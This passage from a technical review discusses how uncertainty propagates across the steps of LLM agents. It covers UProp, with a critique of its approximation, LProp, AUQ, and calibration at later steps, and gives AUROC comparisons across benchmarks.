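When early errors cause later ones, ρ is positive and the simple product underestimates the chance that every step succeeds. A product is exact only if each factor is the chance that a step succeeds given that all earlier steps did. Even then, it does not suit agents that can retry a failed step.

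*UProp* tries to measure this dependence. Duan, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2025), in *UProp*, divide the uncertainty of a decision yₜ into two parts:

H(yₜ) = H(yₜ | y₁, …, yₜ₋₁) + I(yₜ; y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

The first part is the step's own uncertainty, the entropy that remains once the earlier decisions are fixed. The second is the inherited uncertainty, the mutual information between this decision and the earlier ones. Suppose an agent is equally likely to open file A or file B and then reports the number inside. If A contains 10 and B contains 20, the report is certain once the agent has opened a file, so the report's own uncertainty is 0. Across both possibilities, the report's entropy is 0.69, all of it inherited. If both files contain 10, the inherited uncertainty is also 0.

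Computing this exactly would require exploring every possible sequence of decisions. UProp samples ten runs instead. At each step of a run it generates ten candidate decisions, follows one at random and continues. Duan and colleagues then simplify the inherited part until it depends only on how similar the chosen earlier decision is to the other candidates:

inherited uncertainty ≈ −log Σₙ K(distance from the chosen decision to candidate n)

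The function K is largest when the distance is 0. The current decision no longer appears in this formula, so the estimate is the same whether the two files contain different numbers or the same number. It measures how varied the earlier candidates were, not whether the later decision depended on them. The method also measures distance by comparing text, so two differently worded commands with the same effect count as a disagreement.

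Duan and colleagues report that inherited uncertainty dominates after the first few steps, but their formula may produce this pattern by itself. The formula as printed gives about 6.9 for ten candidates even when they are all identical, and the total includes a term like this for every earlier step. The method later adjusts the total for the number of steps, but that does not make the split between inherited uncertainty and the step's own more reliable.

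UProp still ranked runs somewhat better than simpler scores. On tasks in a Linux operating system, its average AUROC over five models was 0.771, compared with 0.748 for the average entropy of the steps. On StrategyQA, a set of multi-step questions, the averages were 0.628 and 0.593. Removing the inherited part lowered UProp's average AUROC on the Linux tasks to 0.718. This is below the result for average entropy, so the drop overstates what the inherited part adds.

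An agent can also reduce uncertainty from earlier steps by looking something up or asking the user a question. Oh and colleagues argue that most methods for estimating uncertainty over several steps miss this because they only carry uncertainty forward. They tested three simple uncertainty scores, each averaged over all of an agent's actions, on simulated customer service tasks. With GPT-4.1 and Kimi-K2.5, AUROC ranged from 0.47 to 0.69. On the telecom tasks, average uncertainty fell more sharply near the end of failed runs than near the end of successful ones.

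*LProp* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer method for revising inherited uncertainty when new evidence arrives. One agent sees private evidence and passes on a list of possible answers, each with a weight and a summary taken from the model's internal state. A second agent receives the list and sees new evidence, and a small trained network updates the weights. In its simplest form, the update multiplies each weight by exp(s), where s measures how far the evidence favours that answer, and rescales the weights to sum to 1. If two answers have weights of 0.7 and 0.3 and the evidence gives the first an s of 0 and the second an s of 1.5, the weights become 0.34 and 0.66, so the second agent can switch to the second answer as well as lower its confidence in the first.

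Shi and colleagues also retested older methods in this setting. The table gives AUROC for Qwen3-8B. AUQ keeps the model's stated confidence and explanations in memory and prompts the model to reconsider when confidence is low.

| Questions | UProp | AUQ | LProp |
|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ (yes/no) | 0.558 | 0.704 | 0.796 |
| StrategyQA (yes/no, several steps) | 0.462 | 0.601 | 0.687 |
| MMLU (mathematics) | 0.643 | 0.667 | 0.810 |
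| HotpotQA (open-ended) | 0.653 | 0.593 | 0.747 |

LProp also had the highest AUROC in all four tests with a Mistral model, and it used 71% fewer tokens than UProp on average. But its network learned from labelled answers, which UProp does not use, so training may explain part of the lead. Each method also produced its own final answers, so the AUROC values are not all based on the same set of mistakes. A more direct comparison between versions of LProp supports passing on more than probabilities, because the full version corrected more wrong answers than either a version that passed on only the probabilities or one that passed on a short written summary. LProp needs access to the model's internal state, so it cannot be used with most commercial models, and it may need new training for a new model.

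When several agents work together, uncertainty can enter at many points. *Runtime Uncertainty Monitoring for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems Using Bayesian Networks* (2026) proposes tracking each agent's own and inherited uncertainty in a Bayesian network, whose explicit probabilities are easier to interpret than a large set of sampled runs.

Measurements on longer tasks suggest that a single calibration figure can hide overconfidence at later steps. Lin and colleagues recorded four models on tasks of up to 50 steps and calculated ECE separately at several points. They found overconfidence at the later points that was not visible when they combined all the points. The agents' stated confidence did not consistently predict success better than a baseline that used only the step number. Identifying which step caused a failure requires labels for individual steps, and Oh and colleagues found that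 only 4 of 44 agent benchmarks evaluate every turn.
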